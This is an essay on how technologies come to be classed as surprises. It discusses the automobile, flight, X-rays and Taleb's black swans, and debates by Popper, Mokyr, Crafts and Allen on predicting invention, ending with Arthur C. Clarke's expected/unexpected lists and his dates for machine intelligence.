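# How technologies come to be classed as unexpected, high-impact surprises

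## What it means to call a technology a surprise

A technological surprise is a technology whose possibility, timing, performance or effects a stated group of people did not expect at a stated date. In ordinary use, the technology must also have mattered. The essayist Nassim Taleb's term "black swan" similarly combines surprise and impact. It refers to an event that is rare, has extreme impact and looks predictable once it has happened. Forecasters use lists of past surprises to estimate the chance of another upheaval, above all from artificial intelligence, so the way technologies are chosen for these lists affects their estimates.

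There is no agreed test for whether a technology counts as a surprise. According to the National Academies' *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter*, the report of a 2009 symposium for American military and intelligence staff, even the people whose job was to prevent technology surprise had no standard definition of it.

### Expectation and impact

Calling a technology a high-impact surprise involves two separate judgements, one about how far people expected it and one about how much it changed. Technologies often meet one criterion but not the other. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) points out that a disruptive technology need not be novel; many disrupt an industry merely because their price or performance crosses a tipping point.

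In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) treat the two judgements as separate criteria, one about who failed to foresee the development and the other about how deeply it disrupted at least one domain. They also require that the development call for a major response, and concede that this leaves the classification partly to policymakers' discretion. This is a weakness for historical purposes, because a response measures alarm, which can come before the consequences or decades after them.

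A claim that a technology was unexpected should specify who did not expect it, at what date, and how far ahead they were looking. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026) defines surprise as a mismatch between expectation and experience, so somebody must hold the expectation. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years earlier than American intelligence had estimated, according to Langan Riekhof and Lin. The test almost certainly did not surprise the physicists who built the bomb.

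Whether a technology counts as a surprise also depends on the date from which it is judged. In *Hazards of Prophecy*, the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke (1962) recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford used to make fun of people who predicted that humanity would harness the energy in matter. Rutherford died in 1937, five years before the first chain reaction started in Chicago. Atomic power was therefore a surprise when judged from Rutherford's lifetime, but by 1942 the team in Chicago was working towards it. A claim of surprise also has to state how far ahead people were trying to predict, because almost any invention looks expected a week before its debut.

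People can also fail to expect something either because they dismissed the idea, as Rutherford did with atomic energy, or because they never had it. According to Clarke, nobody had thought of X-rays before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895. Historians can find dismissals in print, but it is harder to document that nobody had an idea, since a missing prediction may only mean that nobody has searched hard enough for it.

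A judgment of impact also depends on what is affected, over what period, and compared with what. Langan Riekhof and Lin note that almost 70 years passed between Edison's light bulb and the time when most American households had electric light, so someone assessing its impact after 20 years would have judged it much smaller than someone doing so after 70. The comparison requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the technology, given the next best alternative. For the railway, that alternative includes canals and better roads. A technology can be heavily used and still have a modest impact in this sense if something nearly as good was available.

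### Four things that can surprise

A technology can surprise people by being possible at all, by when it arrives, by how well it performs, or by what people use it for and what it does to society. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* defines technology forecasting in similar terms, as predicting the invention, timing, characteristics, performance or rate of diffusion of a machine, material, technique or process. A forecaster can predict any one of these correctly and still be badly wrong about the others.

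Surprises in performance are the easiest to measure, because measures of performance such as speed or cost often follow a trend over time. A forecaster extends the trend forward, and the size of the surprise is the gap between that forecast and the later record. This method assumes that the forces behind the past trend will persist.

The best-known military typology, which the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied to the 2009 symposium, has a different set of four types: major breakthroughs, secret progress that another party reveals, development faster than anyone anticipated, and new applications of existing technology. Breakthroughs correspond roughly to surprises of possibility, fast development to surprises of timing, and new applications to surprises of use. Secret progress concerns who is surprised, since the party keeping the secret knows all along. The list omits slow effects on society,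 which Langan Riekhof and Lin add along with unexpectedly fast or wide adoption. They suspect that the greatest risks now lie more in unplanned uses and long-run disruption than in a failure to foresee particular inventions.

### The automobile in all four senses

Clarke reportedly said that the automobile was very easy to imagine, because everyone could imagine a carriage without a horse, but that it was hard to imagine the consequences of everyone having one, such as vast parking lots and drive-through services. The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions* gives the remark without a source or date. O'Toole (2025), in *Predicting traffic jams, drive-in theaters, and the sexual revolution*, traced one version to a 1953 essay by Isaac Asimov, who thought an automobile would have been easy to predict in 1880 but a traffic problem very hard.

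The remark holds up well on the question of possibility. Clarke quotes the thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon, who wrote of chariots that would move "with incredible rapidity without the help of animals". When motor vehicles appeared, *The Marvelous Vogue of the Automobile*, a newspaper article of August 1899, described them as fulfilling a prophecy by Mother Shipton, a legendary English soothsayer.

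Timing is less clear, and the evidence doesn't support a firm verdict on whether motor vehicles came earlier or later than predicted. Bacon gave no date, so his prediction can't be judged early or late. In 1892 the American Press Association asked 74 prominent men and women to describe life a hundred years on. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Don't Blame the Future* lists among their predictions that electric carriages would replace horses. Seven years later the newspaper article already called the self-propelling vehicle an established part of everyday life. This is only weak evidence of an early arrival, because the forecast described life a century ahead without saying when the change would come, and a few thousand motor carriages had not yet replaced the horse.

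Forecasts of performance were mixed. Wells (1902), in *Anticipations*, expected a private motor carriage that could cover three hundred miles or more in a day, which was sound. He also expected that a light, nearly silent engine with no offensive smell would arrive very soon. The experts the Ladies' Home Journal (1900) consulted about the year 2001 imagined a one-pound motor that could do the work of two or more horses. The panel of 1892 correctly predicted that the horse would be replaced but was wrong about the source of power, at least for the century it was asked about.

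Clarke and Asimov located the surprise in the social effects, but the record supports them less well there. In a book first published in 1901, H. G. Wells described what became the motorway, a wide road reserved for motor traffic, with opposing streams separated and bridges where routes branched. He expected it to be surfaced with asphalt or, more likely, some new substance. He called his next chapter "The Probable Diffusion of Great Cities". The Ladies' Home Journal experts predicted that Americans would live in the suburbs, but they expected the ride to the office to cost a penny fare, so they probably did not have private cars in mind. They also thought that cities would be free of noise, because traffic would run below ground or high above it.

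So some people did foresee parts of a society built around cars, which refutes the claim that nobody could, but not the weaker claim that most people did not. According to the department's history column, none of the 74 contributors of 1892 came close to predicting the real future of the automobile and the highway. There may also be effects that nobody foresaw. The novelist Robert Heinlein wrote in 1966 that he knew of no writer who had foreseen what the car would do to American courtship, though a single earlier prediction would disprove the claim that nobody had.

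### A grid of cases

Combining the two judgements gives four kinds of case. The rows below cover only possibility, and the columns cover effects on daily life and the economy.

| | High impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | Automobile | Flying car |
| **Unexpected** | X-rays | Chemical analysis of the stars |

The flying car is an example of a technology that was long expected but has had little effect. Predictions of it are about as old as the automobile, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *1923 Envisions the Two-Wheeled Flying Car of 1973*. The article describes the "Helicar", a gyroscopically stabilised two-wheeler that the publisher Hugo Gernsback proposed to relieve congestion in New York. Computer-guided "people capsules" for city travel are another example. Engineers had more than thirty such systems under development in 1969, and in 2006 the Department of Transportation's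 columnist pointed to people movers in Detroit and Miami and some success in theme parks.

X-rays belong in the opposite corner, since Clarke says no one had predicted them and they went on to transform medicine. But their place depends on the date. By December 1900, five years after the discovery, the Ladies' Home Journal experts were already extrapolating from it, predicting that physicians would watch a living heart beat by means of "rays of invisible light".

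The remaining cell is the hardest to fill, because people forget unexpected things that changed little. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that humanity could never know the chemical composition of the heavenly bodies. The spectroscope, which reveals composition from light, proved him wrong. Analysing starlight has changed little about how most people live or work, but it transformed astronomy, so anyone who judges impact by the effect on science will move it one cell to the left. The automobile also moves at least part of the way into the unexpected row if we ask whether people foresaw its effects rather than whether they thought it was possible.

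### A test set, and its limits

The railway, the telegraph, the telephone, the automobile, the aeroplane, radio and the internet make a convenient test set for any method of classifying surprises. Few people dispute their importance, but opinions differ on how far anyone foresaw them. Clarke, for one, counted the telephone as expected and radio as unexpected.

The steam locomotive and the internet surprised people in different ways. Looking back, Wells thought the locomotive followed almost inevitably from a century's work on pumping engines, yet Clarke recalls that critics of the first locomotives warned that passengers would suffocate above twenty miles an hour. The internet was surprising mostly because of how it came to be used. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that its designers meant it to connect timesharing mainframe computers, and that it reached ordinary citizens only after personal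 computers and smartphones had spread.

A forecaster who wants to learn from such cases needs a reference class, the set of past cases with which to compare a new one. The base rate is how often something has happened within that class. If 10 of 200 inventions in a class transformed the economy, the base rate of transformation is 5 per cent. The seven test technologies cannot supply a base rate because all of them succeeded. The share with high impact is 100 per cent only because the set leaves out failures such as flying cars and people capsules.

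### What counts as one technology

Whether a technology counts as a surprise also depends on what its name refers to. "The aeroplane" may mean the Wright brothers' machine of 1903, the crossing of the Atlantic, or mass air travel.

Engineers had grounds to expect the powered flight of 1903 if they had read George Cayley, John Stringfellow and Octave Chanute, whose writings, Clarke notes, already contained the basic facts of aeronautics. The astronomer Simon Newcomb did not expect it. He ruled out any "practical machine by which man shall fly long distances through the air", in passages from the 1999 edition of Clarke's book that *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025) reproduces. A short flight did not refute this, since he had specified long distances, and once he heard the news he fell back on the claim that no aeroplane could carry a passenger as well as a pilot.

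The Atlantic crossing was a surprise of performance. Experts in the Ladies' Home Journal predicted that in 2001 electric ships riding on a film of air would travel from New York to Liverpool in two days. John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the ocean nonstop in 1919, in less than a day. Speed and distance records are needed to judge how large a jump that was. The flight proved what aircraft could do, but as a single trip it carried almost nobody.

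Mass air travel had the large impact, and it surprised different people. The experts of 1900 said that airships would not compete successfully with surface cars and ships for passengers. Yet a contributor in 1892 had expected citizens to call for a blimp as commonly as for a buggy, which was roughly right about how common flying would become but wrong about the machine. Clarke listed flying machines among the expected inventions, but elsewhere in the same book he wrote that people of any earlier age would have found the rise of aviation harder to believe than any other development in transport. These statements are compatible because the first is about the idea of a machine that flies and the second is about an industry that carries the public.

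## Theories of unpredictable invention

According to several theories, people could not have predicted the most important inventions. If so, better forecasting would not make such inventions less surprising. The best-known version is Taleb's account of black swans. Philosophers have offered a logical argument for a similar conclusion, and economic historians have asked how much the great inventions of the Industrial Revolution depended on chance.

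### Black swans and grey swans

In the opening pages of *The Black Swan* (2007), reproduced in MacTutor's *Prologue to The Black Swan*, Taleb gives a black swan three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people concoct explanations that make it seem predictable.

The only technological example he gives there is the spread of the internet, which he lists alongside events such as the rise of Hitler and the stock market crash of 1987. Later in the book he adds the computer and the laser, and claims that nobody planned or predicted any of the three. The laser is his clearest case, because the physicists who developed it had few practical uses in mind, and others later used it for eye surgery and data storage.

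Taleb also gives a reason surprise and impact might go together. If everyone can see that a business idea will pay, competitors take it up and the profit disappears, so the largest profits come from ideas that rivals did not expect. This explains why an unexpected invention might enrich its inventor, but not why it should change society more than an expected one would. Many firms rushed to make automobiles, for example, and their competition made cars more important by making them cheaper.

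Taleb calls an event a grey swan if it is rare and consequential but people can at least model its frequency, as with large earthquakes. The models he has in mind come from the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot and use power laws, in which the probability of an event larger than x is proportional to x^(−α), where α is a constant estimated from past events. Events a hundred times as large are a hundred times as rare if α is 1 and a thousand times as rare if α is 1.5, so a small error in α greatly changes the expected number of very large events. Taleb and the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock disagree about how far anyone can trust probabilities for such extremes. Among inventions, a grey swan would be a breakthrough that people had reason to expect at some point without knowing what it would be.

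### Aven's three kinds

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to somebody's knowledge and beliefs. He distinguishes three kinds:

- **Unknown to everyone.** No scientist or other expert has thought of the event. X-rays before 1895 fit this description, if Clarke was right that nobody had imagined them.
- **Unknown to those doing the assessment.** Other people know about it. The atomic bomb of 1945 surprised the general public in this way, because the people building it had kept it secret.
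- **Known but judged negligible.** The assessors have considered the event and dismissed it as too unlikely to matter. Newcomb did this with long-distance flight.

Aven's definition depends on the observer, so one technology can be a different kind of surprise for different people. Newcomb knew of the aeroplane as a possibility but dismissed it, while someone who had never heard of Cayley or Chanute was unaware of a possibility that others knew about.

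Aven designed his typology for risk analysts, who list the events they have considered. Most people in 1890 left no such list, so a historian who finds no mention of a technology in a forecaster's papers often can't tell whether the forecaster had never heard of it or thought it too unlikely to mention.

### How well Taleb's criteria sort technologies

Taleb's third criterion describes how people look back on a technology rather than the technology itself, so two equally surprising inventions could be classed differently only because historians had told a neater story about one. The criterion also excludes inventions that people still acknowledge as surprises. If everyone continues to agree that nobody foresaw X-rays, then X-rays are not a black swan, although they meet the other two criteria better than the internet does. Taleb could answer that people always explain events after the fact,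 but then every event would meet the criterion and it would not distinguish anything. Psychologists can measure hindsight bias, but it is more useful as a warning about how people judge the first criterion than as part of the definition.

Whether an event meets the first criterion depends on the observer, as Taleb accepts. In his example, a farmer feeds a turkey every day for a thousand days, and its slaughter is then a black swan for the turkey but not for the butcher. The internet raises the same problem. Engineers built it deliberately over many years, so they must have thought it possible. Its spread to ordinary households surprised many of them, which may be why Taleb names the spread as a black swan rather than the network itself.

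Read strictly, Taleb's first criterion leaves almost no cases. If one earlier prediction disqualifies a technology, Roger Bacon's chariots rule out the automobile and Cayley's writings rule out the aeroplane. Taleb's word "convincingly" allows a looser reading, in which an earlier prediction counts only if it gave people good reason to believe it. But this makes the category enormous, and Taleb writes that "just about everything of significance around you might qualify". Taleb does not state how many people, and with what expertise, must have taken a prediction seriously for it to count, and the criterion is not usable without such a threshold.

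### The argument that nobody can predict a new idea

The philosopher Karl Popper tried to show that some predictions are impossible in principle. He was arguing against historicism, his term for theories, such as Marxism, that claim to foresee the course of history. A commentary on Mises Wire sets out his argument in three steps: the growth of knowledge influences the course of history; no rational method can predict the future growth of knowledge; therefore, no rational method can predict the course of history. Popper's reason for the second step is that if we could predict a piece of future knowledge, we would already know it, and it would not be future knowledge.

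Alasdair MacIntyre applied this to invention in *After Virtue* (1981). He imagined two people in the Stone Age, one of whom predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done so. The argument runs as follows:

1. To predict a particular invention, a person must say what it will be.
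2. If the invention rests on a radically new concept, saying what it will be means explaining that concept.
3. Anyone who can explain the concept already has it.
4. So the concept already exists when the person makes the prediction, and its discovery no longer lies in the future.

This argument is convincing when applied to the content of an idea. It holds even for careful, well-informed forecasters, so more data or better training would not overcome it. It also explains why historians should not expect to find a detailed description of X-rays from before 1895.

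But people can have the idea of a machine before they can build one that works. MacIntyre's Stone Age speaker could explain a wheel without being able to make one, and people had the idea of a flying machine for centuries before anyone flew. The argument doesn't rule out that people in those centuries could have predicted powered flight, or even its approximate date. The same is true of the automobile.

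*Can we predict the future course of history*, by the blogger naimisha_forest, illustrates Popper's point with someone in 1957 who had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work. That person would have needed to think of packet switching, the method of breaking messages into small blocks that travel separately. But the argument rules out only detailed predictions like this one. Without knowing about packet switching, someone in 1957 could still have predicted that distant computers would exchange messages.

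The argument also applies only to "radically" new concepts, and there is no independent test of what is radical. If someone did predict an invention, a defender could always reply that its concept was not radically new. Popper himself limited his conclusion to developments that depend on the growth of knowledge, and allowed that social scientists could still predict what would happen under stated conditions.

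### Predicting functions instead of devices

S. Colum Gilfillan, an American sociologist who studied invention, argued in the 1930s that forecasters should predict what inventions would do and leave open how they would do it. One of his examples was flying in fog. Inventors were working on many unrelated solutions, and nobody could be sure which would succeed. But because there were so many, a forecaster could be fairly confident that someone would solve the problem. The forecast did not require the forecaster to invent anything, so MacIntyre's argument does not apply to it.

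Gilfillan thought rough timing was predictable too, because he estimated that about fifty years usually passed between the first serious work on an important invention and its important use. On this view, a forecaster can often anticipate an invention by looking at what people are already trying to build. A forecaster can also extend a trend in speed or cost without knowing which future design will continue it.

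A prediction of function can fail in several ways. The function may be impossible. People worked for centuries on perpetual motion and on turning base metals into gold, so great effort does not show that success is near. The function may also be possible but depend on knowledge that nobody has yet. *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, a working paper by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (1975), gives two examples. Sick people had always wanted better medicine, but much of the progress had to wait for bacteriology in the later nineteenth century. British forgemasters began looking in the 1730s for a better way to make wrought iron with coal instead of charcoal, and finding one took half a century. A forecaster in 1740 could have named the function correctly and still been wrong about the date by decades.

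Finally, some inventions perform functions nobody was asking for. Röntgen, for example, was not trying to help surgeons see broken bones when he discovered X-rays. Gilfillan's method is therefore best suited to improvements in things people already do, such as travelling faster or sending messages further. Most of the seven test technologies are improvements of this kind. The telegraph and the telephone offered quicker communication at a distance, which people had wanted long before anyone understood electricity.

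### Macroinventions and microinventions

The economic historian Joel Mokyr made unpredictability part of a theory of how technology develops. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), he divided inventions into microinventions and macroinventions. Microinventions are small steps that improve, adapt and streamline existing techniques. Macroinventions are radically new ideas that have no clear precedent and come almost out of nothing. *Innovation as economic history* (Nuvolari, 2026) quotes both definitions.

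Mokyr's examples of macroinventions include the windmill, the mechanical clock and the hot-air balloon. Ballooning changed the economy very little, which shows that the term refers to an invention's novelty rather than its impact. An industry can also make large gains from microinventions alone. In *Bottom-up or top-down*, Mokyr cites work by Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda on eighteenth-century British watchmaking, where productivity rose continuously without any macroinvention.

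According to Mokyr, the two kinds of invention also have different causes. Macroinventions usually come from lucky breakthroughs and depend only weakly on prices or profits. Microinventions come from systematic work, and economic conditions strongly influence how much of that work people do. If he is right, forecasters should do much better at predicting how an existing technology will improve than at predicting the next new one. Nuvolari reports that his quantitative research with Valentina Tartari and Matteo Tranchero supports a role for luck in the macroinventions of the Industrial Revolution.

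It is hard to decide what counts as a clear precedent. Robert Allen (2010), in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, traces Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 back through earlier experiments. Otto von Guericke had used a pump to remove the air from a cylinder, so that the weight of the atmosphere drove a piston down. Denis Papin then did without the pump by filling the cylinder with steam and condensing it. Newcomen turned this into a machine that could drain a mine. A London merchant in 1712 might have found the engine wholly new, while someone who had followed Papin's work would have recognised the principle. So whether an invention is "without a clear precedent" depends on the observer, much as Taleb's first criterion does.

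### Was Britain lucky to be first?

Crafts argued in 1975, before Mokyr introduced the word "macroinvention", that if luck plays a part in major inventions, it may also have helped decide where the Industrial Revolution began. Historians had long asked why England industrialised before France. Crafts narrowed the question to why two cotton-spinning machines, James Hargreaves's spinning jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame, were invented in England, and then asked what would count as an answer.

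Suppose the date of these inventions depends on a country's conditions and on chance. Crafts writes this as a regression:

Y = α + β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ + ε

A regression model can express the date of the decisive inventions, Y, as a sum of conditions, X, such as the level of demand or the state of science, each weighted by a β that measures how much it matters. A final term, ε, covers everything else, including luck. To estimate the βs, a historian would need many cases, but there was only one first Industrial Revolution. With a single observation, nobody can tell whether England had better conditions or a more favorable ε. Some features that historians praise because England had them might have delayed the inventions.

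Crafts compares this to football. In the 1932–33 season, the minor club Walsall beat the much stronger Arsenal 2–0 in the FA Cup, but hardly anyone would conclude that Walsall would have won most of a long series of matches. Similarly, a country with the lower chance of success could win a race that took place only once.

He also argues that the race was close. He cites estimates by the economic historian Walt Rostow that income per head grew by 27 per cent in France and 29 per cent in Britain between 1700 and 1780. French inventors came close to anticipating Hargreaves at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s. But Rostow's figures also provide evidence that the race was uneven. Dividing cotton consumption by population gives about 0.16 pounds per person in Britain in 1700 and less than 0.03 in France. Britain therefore had a much larger cotton trade for its size before the new machines, and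 more people with a reason to improve spinning.

Early luck could also have lasting effects. Crafts points out that one decisive invention may greatly raise the chance of others, so Britain's lead in 1790 doesn't prove that it had better prospects in 1740. This makes his argument hard to refute, since a British advantage found late in the century may be a result of that early luck.

Crafts thought luck explained only part of the Industrial Revolution. He separated the question of why England was first from the question of why it happened in the eighteenth century. He suggested that in 1700 it might have been almost certain that somebody somewhere would make the decisive inventions by 1800. Simultaneous invention, in which several people independently invent the same thing, lends some support to this view. If he is right, an invention could be almost inevitable within a century and still surprise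 people by where and when it appears. This fits well with Gilfillan's claim that functions are easier to predict than particular devices.

### Mokyr's reply: useful knowledge

Mokyr calls Crafts's paper influential and thinks Crafts wrote it "only partly tongue in cheek". He agrees that macroinventions involve luck, but he doesn't think they explain Britain's lead, which he attributes mainly to the long series of improvements that followed them.

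His explanation rests on what he calls useful knowledge, which includes propositional knowledge of how nature behaves and prescriptive knowledge, or instructions for making or doing something. People can use a technique successfully with very little understanding of why it works. The naval surgeon James Lind, for instance, found that citrus fruit prevented scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamin C. But without that understanding, it is harder to improve a technique or adapt it to a new purpose.

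Mokyr (2005) argues in *Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology* that earlier macroinventions did not start an industrial revolution because their inventors knew too little about the natural processes involved to keep improving them. Medieval Europe produced the mechanical clock, spectacles and movable type, yet Mokyr puts growth before the Industrial Revolution at only 0.15 to 0.20 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent or more afterwards. Income takes roughly 350 to 460 years to double at the earlier rates and about 47 years at 1.5 per cent.

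More knowledge makes invention less wasteful without making it fully predictable. Mokyr (2008), in *The Contribution of Economic History to the study of Innovation*, compares invention to trying every bottle on the shelf, and says that better knowledge at least reduces the number of shelves. He adds that inventors are often surprised by what their successful inventions turn out to do, partly because other people combine them with techniques the inventors never had in mind.

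The theory is better at explaining why Western Europe industrialised in the eighteenth century than why Britain led, because scientists across Europe shared the same knowledge. As Nuvolari notes, France and the Netherlands had their own versions of the Enlightenment. To explain Britain's lead, Mokyr has to add that the British version was more practical, and that Britain had an unusual number of skilled craftsmen who could turn designs into working machines. Crafts would presumably ask how anyone could test this explanation when only one country industrialised first.

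Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half. The committee credited him with "having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress". Its popular account, *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), lists these prerequisites as a continual flow of useful knowledge, people with the practical and commercial skill to apply it, and a society open to change. The account does not mention macroinventions. The prize therefore recognised Mokyr's explanation of why technology kept improving, and is not evidence for his claim that macroinventions come from luck.

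### Allen's reply: prices

Allen gives much less weight to chance. He argues that the ideas behind the famous inventions were often banal, and that the hard part was the long, expensive work of making them function. People did that work where they expected it to be profitable. In eighteenth-century Britain, wages were high and coal was cheap, so it was profitable to develop machines that used less labour and more energy and equipment.

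The spinning jenny let a woman spin in a couple of hours the pound of coarse yarn that had taken her a whole day on a wheel. It cost considerably more than a wheel, so it was worth buying only where wages were high. Britain had over 20,000 jennies in 1787, while France had only 900 in 1790.

These figures count against Crafts's argument, which assumes that France would have had the first Industrial Revolution if a Frenchman had invented the machines first. French manufacturers made little use of the jenny even when they could get it, so a Frenchman who invented it in 1750 might have been forgotten. The figures are not decisive, however, because they don't show how much low wages, rather than other obstacles, kept the French from buying jennies.

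The steam engine followed a similar course. The science behind it came from several countries, but Newcomen developed his engine in Britain, which had Europe's largest mining industry and coal pits where fuel was very cheap. An early engine of 1727 burned 44 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour. By 1847 the best engines needed only 3 pounds and were worth using even where coal was expensive. A forecaster could have predicted the spread of steam power better from the trend in engines' coal consumption than from a theory of genius.

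Allen and Mokyr disagree partly because they use the term "macro-invention" differently. Allen means an invention that greatly changes the mix of labour, capital and energy, while Mokyr means an idea without precedent. The jenny can be a macro-invention in Allen's sense even if the idea behind it was simple, so evidence that prices encouraged its development does not show that prices produce radically new ideas.

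Allen concedes that high wages alone do not explain industrialisation, because late medieval Europe had them too and did not industrialise. He therefore adds rising literacy and numeracy and the discoveries of seventeenth-century science. Some historians doubt that British wages were as high as he believes. Nuvolari reports that Mokyr, Kelly and Ó Gráda found industry often starting in English counties where wages were fairly low but skilled mechanical workers were plentiful. Nuvolari thinks the two explanations may be complementary, with knowledge enabling people to invent and prices giving them a reason to do so.

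Patents give researchers thousands of cases to compare, whereas the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Hanlon and Rosenberger (2022), in *Why Britain*, used British and French patents to map how work in one technology influenced invention in others. They found that British inventors worked in more central technologies, where an advance was more likely to help inventors in other fields, which is evidence of a systematic British advantage. But in a later version of the study (Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann, 2026), the British patents begin in 1700 and the French ones only in 1791, about two decades after the spinning jenny and the water frame. The comparison therefore cannot show which country had the better chance in 1740, and Britain's early success in cotton may have helped to create the advantage seen in the patents.

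## Lists and typologies drawn up by judgement

Many classifications of surprising technologies are lists drawn up by one person or a small group, who chose a criterion and placed each invention where they judged it belonged. An early example is the pair of columns in Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which formed part of his argument about why forecasters fail.

### Clarke's two columns

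Clarke listed sixteen entries under "The Unexpected" beside sixteen under "The Expected". In the 1999 edition, which Arsov transcribes, the unexpected entries include X-rays, nuclear energy, radio and television, photography, sound recording, transistors, lasers, quantum mechanics and relativity. The expected ones include automobiles, flying machines, steam engines, submarines, spaceships and telephones, along with death rays, immortality, invisibility and telepathy.

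Clarke puts something in the unexpected column if, to the best of his knowledge, nobody foresaw it "very much in advance of the moment of revelation", and in the expected column if the concept has been around for hundreds or thousands of years. An invention first imagined fifty years before it arrived does not clearly meet either criterion.

A technology can be "expected" in this sense even if competent people did not think it would happen. Clarke lists flying machines as expected, yet he also writes that scientists at the start of the twentieth century almost unanimously called heavier-than-air flight impossible.

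The columns can't show what share of inventions came as a surprise, because everything in the unexpected column had already happened, while the expected column mixes achievements with things that may be impossible. Only six of the sixteen expected entries are plainly machines that people had built by 1999. The unexpected column also includes theories and natural phenomena, such as relativity and the ionosphere, whereas the expected column consists mostly of powers that people have long wished for. Nobody could have wished for the ionosphere in the way that people wished to fly before they knew any aerodynamics. Including scientific discoveries therefore makes the unexpected column longer than it would be in a list of machines.

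Clarke did not search earlier writing for predictions, and this matters for his entry on nuclear energy. He lists it as unforeseen, but says in the same chapter that Rutherford mocked people who predicted it. Clarke could answer that they foresaw the energy but not the means of releasing it. In the 1962 text of the chapter, reproduced in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke*, he writes that people who believed in atomic energy almost certainly pictured complicated electrical "atom smashers". In fact, bringing two pieces of uranium together was enough. In Gilfillan's terms, people had predicted the function but not the device, and a single entry for "nuclear energy" cannot record both facts.

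### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

Clarke also sorted forecasters' mistakes into two classes. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept the conclusion they point to. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts, but the vital ones are still undiscovered and the forecaster does not allow that they might exist. He put Newcomb's dismissal of flight in the first class, and Comte's claim about the stars and Rutherford's about atomic energy in the second.

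His most detailed example of a failure of nerve is a calculation that Professor A. W. Bickerton published in 1926 to show that nobody could shoot a projectile to the Moon. To escape the Earth, a projectile needs a speed of about 7 miles a second, which gives each gram an energy of 15,180 calories. Nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500 calories per gram. Bickerton concluded that the explosive had only a tenth of the energy it needed to escape, even if it carried nothing.

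Bickerton's arithmetic was right, but the fuel does not have to escape the Earth, because a rocket burns it fairly close to the Earth and passes the energy on to the payload. A tenfold shortfall means only that each pound of payload needs at least ten pounds of fuel, and considerably more to carry the tanks and engine. Kerosene burned with liquid oxygen also has more energy for its weight than nitroglycerine, as the rocket pioneers Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Robert Goddard had explained years before. A Soviet probe hit the Moon 33 years after Bickerton's paper.

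The distinction helps classify technologies: well-informed people at the time could have expected a technology whose critics suffered a failure of nerve, but probably nobody could have expected one whose critics suffered a failure of imagination. But the two failures are hard to tell apart without hindsight. We know that Newcomb had the vital facts about flight only because flight turned out to need no others. Someone who dismissed antigravity in 1903 because no known force could produce it would have reasoned much as Newcomb did about aeroplanes, and would have been right so far.

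Some of Clarke's cases also concern cost and timing more than possibility. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime science, told a Senate committee that a 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb was impossible "for many years". The bomb weighed five tons, so the rocket would have needed to weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 for the German V-2. The United States virtually abandoned long-range rockets for almost five years, while the Soviet Union built the 200-ton rocket and later used it to win the race into space. Clarke calls this the greatest failure of nerve in history. But Bush had ruled out such a rocket only for a period, and the Soviet Union succeeded partly because it was willing to pay for one.

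Clarke did not use his terms consistently. In an essay of about 1970, he applies "failure of imagination" to the chief engineer of the British Post Office, who supposedly said that Britain did not need the telephone because it had plenty of messenger boys. The engineer knew the telephone existed but failed to imagine what it would do to business and social life. The essay also calls the telephone and the car "unanticipated inventions", although the book puts both in the expected column, presumably because the essay is about their consequences. But Clarke had also written in American Heritage in 1962 that nobody can ever foresee the full impact of a major invention. By that standard, the unexpected column would need to include every important technology.

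### The timetable for thinking machines

Clarke says in his introduction to *Profiles of the Future* that he is concerned with what will happen, not when, but the book ends with a timetable running to 2100. A partial copy of the timetable, posted on a pilots' forum by a user named tinerj, gives 2000 for artificial intelligence and 2080 for machine intelligence that exceeds ours. The cover of the paperback edition (1964) carries a similar prediction, of machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human beings by 2100. The exact dates are a little uncertain, because the forum copy puts a "global library" in 2010 but SwayBlog's *Profiles of the Future by Arthur C Clarke review* has it arriving by 2000.

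Clarke's other forecasts gave much earlier dates for machine intelligence. While working on the script of *2001: A Space Odyssey* in the mid-1960s, he thought 1992 a reasonable date for a computer like HAL, the film's talking machine. In the essay of about 1970, he expected ultra-intelligent machines "probably" by 2001. He later forecast that artificial intelligence would reach human levels by 2020, according to Publishers Weekly's *Predictions*.

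These forecasts describe somewhat different achievements, but their dates span almost ninety years, from 1992 to 2080. Clarke never seems to have doubted that such machines were possible. He also considered the idea very old, and traced the worry that human creations might destroy their makers back about three thousand years to the myth of Daedalus. By his own criterion, intelligent machines were expected, even though he could not settle on a date.

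### Would it baffle Archimedes?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, tried to work out how Clarke had made his choices. He writes on his blog, The Technium, that Clarke used no data that Kelly knows of and did not look for the earliest mention of each invention. Kelly thinks Clarke applied a "perplex the ancient" test, judging whether a brilliant inventor of the past, such as Leonardo da Vinci or Benjamin Franklin, would understand the device's basic function and workings or be completely confounded by it.

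Clarke's chapter includes a test in which he imagines showing modern machines to Franklin, Galileo, Leonardo and Archimedes. The workmanship of a diesel engine or a helicopter would astonish them, but they would understand how it worked. A television set or a nuclear reactor would baffle them, because they had no concept of an electron beam or atomic fission.

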